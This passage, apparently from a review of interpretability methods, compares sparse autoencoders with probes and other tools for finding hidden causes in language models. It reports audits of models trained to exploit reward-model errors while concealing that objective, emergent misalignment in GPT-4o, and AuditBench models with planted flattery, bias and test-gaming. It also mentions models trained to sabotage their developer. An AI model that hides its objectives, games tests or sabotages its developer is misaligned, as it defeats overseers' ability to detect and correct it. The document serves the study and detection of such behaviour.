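Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information about a text than the original activation. The SAE computes its features from the activation, so a classifier trained on the activation could in principle learn anything that one trained on the features could. It could also use information that the features miss, which is left in the SAE's error term.

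Still, with only ten labelled examples, an SAE feature that matches the concept could be more useful than thousands of numbers that contain slightly more information. The results with scarce data suggest that the features seldom matched the concepts well enough to help. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a network's true features might offer only a small advantage over an ordinary probe, so the SAE's worse results don't prove that its features are wrong.

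Labels also let a supervised method learn the concept directly. Suppose an SAE has features for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics. A researcher who uses one of these features to detect mathematics will miss the texts that only the other detects. A probe can learn a single direction that covers both. DAS has a further advantage in the benchmark because its training maximises the accuracy that the benchmark measures.

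Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would make SAE research a lower priority because of the negative results on probing and steering. That is reasonable for a team that wants better detectors or better control over a model. It is less clearly justified for a team that wants to use SAEs to generate hypotheses, because the probing and steering evaluations both gave the methods the concept in advance.

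In the case of the refusal about the lights, a researcher who already suspects the word "kill" has good reason, based on these comparisons, to start with DAS or with a probe followed by patching, at least in models like those compared, which have up to 9 billion parameters. But if nobody has suspected the cause, there are no labels to train on, and these scores don't show which method would find it.

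## Which methods find causes that nobody anticipated?

Researchers can search over components or features without naming a cause, but they must still supply other inputs first. The table shows what each kind of search requires beforehand and what a person still has to do afterwards.

| Method | Behaviour | Contrasting prompts | Unit | Named variable or labels | Work left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
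| Component search | An output measure | Yes, unless the researcher ablates | Heads, MLPs or neurons | None | Find out what the selected components do |
| Probe | None | None | A direction in a chosen layer | A label for every example | Test whether the network uses the information |
| Distributed alignment search | The output that each swap should produce | Base and source inputs | A subspace in a chosen layer | An algorithm with named variables | Rule out other variables that fit as well |
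| Sparse feature circuit | An output measure | Yes, unless the researcher ablates | SAE features | None | Label the features |
| Attribution graph | One output on one prompt | None | Transcoder features | None | Label and group the features |
| Automatic clustering of behaviours | None, only a large collection of text | None | SAE features | None | Interpret the clusters and label the features |

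Even a pair of contrasting prompts contains part of a hypothesis. If a model refuses to answer "How do I kill the lights?", a researcher who compares that prompt with "How do I dim the lights?" has already guessed that the verb matters. An attribution graph could trace the refusal back to "kill" without that guess. A much simpler experiment, replacing each word in turn and checking whether the model still refuses, could also identify the word, but it wouldn't show whether the word acts through a representation of harm.

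In a feature search, researchers don't need a hypothesis until they label the features. Recognising a concept is easier than thinking of it in advance, as the SHIFT results on gender showed. But a labeller who doesn't recognise the concept may give the feature a familiar but wrong name.

A component search also lets researchers wait until after the search to form a hypothesis, and it can find causes they didn't expect. Researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 small only because ablating the name mover heads did so little damage. But working out what the backup heads do took a series of experiments, while a good feature may take only a few minutes of reading to understand.

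The choice of output limits what a search can find as well. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, point out that a circuit usually explains one completion that the researcher chose, and a paraphrase of it might come from a different mechanism. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each answer in two ways, by its meaning and by how strongly each transcoder feature on the question promoted the answer's tokens. They then grouped the answers by minimising

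$$\text{cost} = H + \beta\,\big[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma) D_{\text{mechanism}}\big].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the clusters, which is higher when there are more clusters of similar size. Each $D$ measures how far answers lie from the centre of their cluster. A larger $\beta$ gives more and tighter clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the relative weight of meaning and mechanism.

Clusters based on both meaning and mechanism had a lower combined spread than clusters based on either alone in 94% of settings, as expected, because the method directly minimises this spread. The more useful finding is that answers with similar meanings can depend on different features. The researcher no longer has to pick an answer, but must still choose the question and interpret the clusters.

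### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have done badly on tasks that take a concept as input and well on tasks that produce concepts as output. In detection and steering, the researcher names a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the method detects it or steers the model with it. Researchers also named the concept in a failed attempt to make a model forget knowledge related to biosecurity. In other studies, the researcher asks which concepts meet some condition, and the SAE supplies candidates.

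An unknown concept here is one that the researcher cannot name beforehand as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. People know what surprise is, for example, but may not know whether surprising headlines get more clicks. A less familiar case is the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One feature represents that the sum ends in 5, another that the problem is roughly 40 plus 50, and together they promote "95".

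They give two reasons why SAEs should suit such questions. First, an SAE provides a list of concepts that is short enough to search but still contains specific ones. If the only relevant feature responded to all animals, it could not reveal that a model had planned to write "rabbit". Second, unreliable features do less harm in this kind of search. A feature that is inactive on half of all headlines about protest is a bad detector, but it can still suggest that protest matters. The researcher can then label every headline for protest and stop using the feature.

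This second reason applies to false suggestions but not to omissions. If a feature misses so many protest headlines that it doesn't predict clicks, the researcher won't select it, and nobody will think to test protest as a cause.

The distinction fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results, so the fit is only weak evidence for it. A stronger test would compare SAEs with other methods on questions whose answers the researchers don't know. The rhyme-planning experiments showed that features can reveal an unexpected mechanism, but they didn't show that other methods would have missed it. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that better SAE methods will become competitive on tasks that involve known concepts, and they acknowledge that some researchers consider those tasks more important.

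### Generating hypotheses from text

The best evidence with baselines comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five people wrote this paper and the position paper that cites it as a success. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts in a text that predict an outcome, such as concepts in headlines that predict clicks. It has three steps:

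1. Turn each text into an embedding, a single vector for the whole text, and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature in words.

Researchers can select features with LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets most features' weights to zero. The description of each selected feature then becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

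Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with asking a language model for hypotheses, with counting words and phrases, and with topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. On synthetic data, where they knew the right answers, they scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of proposed hypotheses that are right and the share of right hypotheses that the method proposes. HypotheSAEs scored at least 0.06 higher than the baselines. On real data, Movva and colleagues report about twice as many statistically significant findings, with 10 to 100 times less computation than recent methods based on language models. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful.

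Selecting coordinates of the embedding directly did worse than using an SAE. This comparison is the most informative because the embeddings and the other steps stay the same. It supports the claim that an SAE helps people find concepts they hadn't named.

However, predicting an outcome from text doesn't trace a cause in a model. The SAE's input is embeddings from a network, but human readers produce the clicks, so the network contains no mechanism behind the clicks to find. The relationship may not be causal for the readers either. Headlines about protest might get more clicks only because editors put them at the top of the page. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers account for such variables when they select features, but they have to specify the variables first.

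The same approach can reveal how language models differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that tables appeared in GPT-OSS-120B's responses 38.1 percentage points more often than in a Qwen3 model's, and garbled characters 35.4 points more often. Few people would have thought to test for garbled characters. But these are differences in behaviour, and explaining them would require intervening on the models.

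### Four teams and a hidden objective

An audit comes closer to this problem, because the auditors must find something that somebody else has hidden in a model. For the audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models. According to the documents, reward models make 52 systematic errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

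Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors, and it began to exploit the other five as well. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to attribute a strange behaviour to the invented errors and list more than 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the errors.

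| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Elapsed working hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and SAEs | An SAE feature for errors in reward models | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data and SAEs | SAE features, and supplying the start of the model's reply | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Supplying the start of the reply, and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
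| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No discovery | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1's result seems to be a success for features, but the search started with a useful hint. The team's one researcher entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", taking the phrase "potentially concerning" from the instructions, and inspected the features that were active at the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was active on the invented documents.

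The division into teams also makes the result look better than it was. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs and split it only after this researcher had solved the problem in 1.5 hours, so that time is the fastest from a larger group. Everyone else with SAEs took longer than team 3, which had no SAEs.

Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search could have replaced the SAE. They ranked the training documents by how similar their embeddings were to that of team 1's sentence, and an invented document came 20th. The embeddings came from a small separate model, not the one under audit. Team 1's feature may therefore have detected only that the sentence and the document were both about the behaviour of AI systems.

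SAEs also worked in cases where semantic search failed. One was a transcript in which the model simply put chocolate in a recipe, and another was the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Of the SAE's million features, 83 were active on this token more than 90% of the time, and two of the 83 concerned errors in reward models. This is better evidence that features can reveal knowledge that the text doesn't mention. But the researchers ran these tests after they knew the answer, and a blind auditor would have had 83 features to interpret.

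The causal evidence is also weaker than the success rate suggests. All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the invented documents, which doesn't identify the mechanism that produced the behaviour. When Marks and colleagues later changed the activations of the relevant features, the effects were often large, but for some of the errors, strengthening a feature made the odd behaviour less likely, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Team 4's failure doesn't show the value of SAEs either, since that team had neither the weights nor the training data.

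### A persona behind bad advice

In a second case, misalignment spread from a narrow task to other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on bad advice in other fields can have the same effect. After training on incorrect car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

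In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, who had access to GPT-4o's activations, used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. On 44 test prompts, they compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, and kept about 1,000 features with large increases. They added each of these features' directions to the original model's activations and had another model grade the answers. They then selected the ten features that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Subtracting these features' directions from the misaligned models' activations made the models less misaligned.

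The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called a "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this imitation because the characters would also give bad advice. The model then took on their other behaviour as well.

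A researcher thinking only about insecure code might not have guessed this explanation. Features were one source for it, but someone could also have formed the hypothesis by reading the intermediate steps that OpenAI's reasoning models write before they answer. After similar training, some of these steps mentioned a "bad boy persona".

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues averaged a model's activations over misaligned responses and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Removing the resulting direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in models fine-tuned on different data. This method required labelled responses but no SAE. The feature-based search also used labels, because the grader's scores determined which ten features were kept. Subtracting averages is the simpler method for controlling a known behaviour.

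The features gave a more detailed explanation. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. A single average direction can separate these effects only if someone first thinks to label them separately. Wang and colleagues also report that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but this is their impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

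"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" tested whether researchers could have found the features linked to a model's misalignment without knowing that the model was misaligned. The test compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased most, so a person who read 100 descriptions might have noticed them. In another test, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

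These results are the best evidence here that features can give early warning. Wang and colleagues concede that the case was easy, because the behaviour was already known, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was too brief to change much else. They don't know how to test the features' causal role without a behaviour to measure.

### Planted behaviours in 56 models

One audit and one case of misalignment can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as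 a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model writes many openings, which the audited model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations, and the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many prompts and the start of each reply | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
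| Steering the audited model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations at all. SAEs helped little with any type of model. Activation oracles did better, beating the agent without extra tools on 8 of the 14 behaviours. An oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so it describes them in words without a dictionary of features.

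The value of interpretability tools also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. When models had learned it from documents that described it and had received only the weaker concealment training, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with tools that use activations, compared with 40.2% without extra tools. When the concealment training was stronger, the tools made the agent slightly less successful.

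SAEs did help the agent find one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. In one type of model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with SAE features about governance and regulation. But in the same test, it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two of the tools that don't use activations.

Another model cheats on coding problems by writing answers that fit only the test cases. The SAE showed relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent didn't turn them into the right hypothesis. It asked general questions about code and missed the behaviour.

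The SAEs in AuditBench were at a disadvantage compared with those in the hidden-objective audit, which had been trained on data that included the invented documents. AuditBench used public SAEs that another company had released in January 2025 for the original Llama model, so they may have had no feature for some of the planted behaviours. The agent also saw only the features active on 50 generic prompts. The benchmark is therefore evidence about how ready-made SAEs perform with this kind of automated auditor, and it doesn't show the best that SAEs can do.

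AuditBench also measures whether the agent finds a behaviour, not whether it finds the internal cause. A tool can make a model reveal a preference for Russia without showing which activations produce that preference. Finding the behaviour may be enough for developers who want to know what a model does, but it doesn't show which method would best explain the preference.

### False discoveries

A search through many features will find some that match the outcome by chance. If 1,000 features have no relationship to an outcome and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, about 50 will appear significant. To keep the chance of even one false discovery at 5% or less, the researcher can divide the level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005%.

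Another solution is to select features on one half of the data and test them on the other. If the first half yields ten features and none is real, on average only 0.5 will pass a 5% test on the second half. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends that researchers who generate hypotheses from many candidates also use statistical tests that account for the number of candidates.

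These corrections account for chance but not for misleading labels. A label describes the texts that activate a feature, and those texts may not reveal the feature's effects. Of the ten features that most strongly steered GPT-4o towards misalignment, one was labeled "misc. fiction/narration" and another "first person narrative". Someone who read only the labels would have had little reason to suspect either feature. Conversely, a feature with an alarming label may have no effect.

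Researchers also make false discoveries when they rank features by activation instead of effect. Suppose $h_2 = 0$ on every prompt in a dataset, and one network outputs $h_1$ while another outputs $h_1 + 5h_2$. Their outputs are the same on all the data, so any score based on activations and outputs is the same for both. But raising $h_2$ by 1 increases the second network's output by 5 and doesn't change the first's.

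Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this result and measure how much it matters in practice. In one example, Gemma-2-9B has a 34.9% probability of completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish". Zeroing the feature that a statistical score ranked first hardly changed this probability, while zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing their main results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

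Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the effect of setting single features to zero in four models. One used a linear probe fitted to activations and outputs, and the other used the gradient, as attribution patching does. Where there was any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

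The study of GPT-4o shows the same gap between activation and effect. The ten features that best controlled misalignment ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activation. Activation scores are still useful for narrowing millions of features to a manageable number, as long as researchers then use interventions to choose among them. The gradient can also help with that choice, but it is reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues strengthened features by five times their highest observed activation, the gradient estimates were far off for most of them.

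### A fairer contest

None of the published comparisons covered here tests component searches, labelled directions and features on the same unknown cause. In a fair comparison, organisers would plant causes in models, and auditors would look for them without knowing what they were. The organisers can plant the internal variable itself in small networks built to run a known program, but in large models they can plant only training data. They must then test what the model learned from that data, as Marks and colleagues did with the five errors they left out of the rewards.

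Each method should get the same amount of auditor time and computing, including any used to train an SAE or an oracle. Searching the training data should be one of the methods, because it could have solved the hidden-objective audit. Auditors should name the cause, say where the network represents it, and predict the result of an intervention before anyone runs it. Without that prediction, the contest would reward auditors who find a strange behaviour but can't explain it.

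Scoring should also subtract points for wrong guesses. AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of ten guesses is right, so an auditor whose guesses each had an independent 5% chance of being right would succeed in about 40% of runs, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. Some of the models should have nothing planted in them, to show how often each method leads auditors to report a cause that isn't there.

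Some of the materials already exist. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of the model with the hidden objective in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Anthropic has also tested its own audits in a blind game, using three models it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. Human auditors can attempt each model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Large comparisons will therefore depend on automated auditors, and a method may appear to fail only because the auditor uses it badly.
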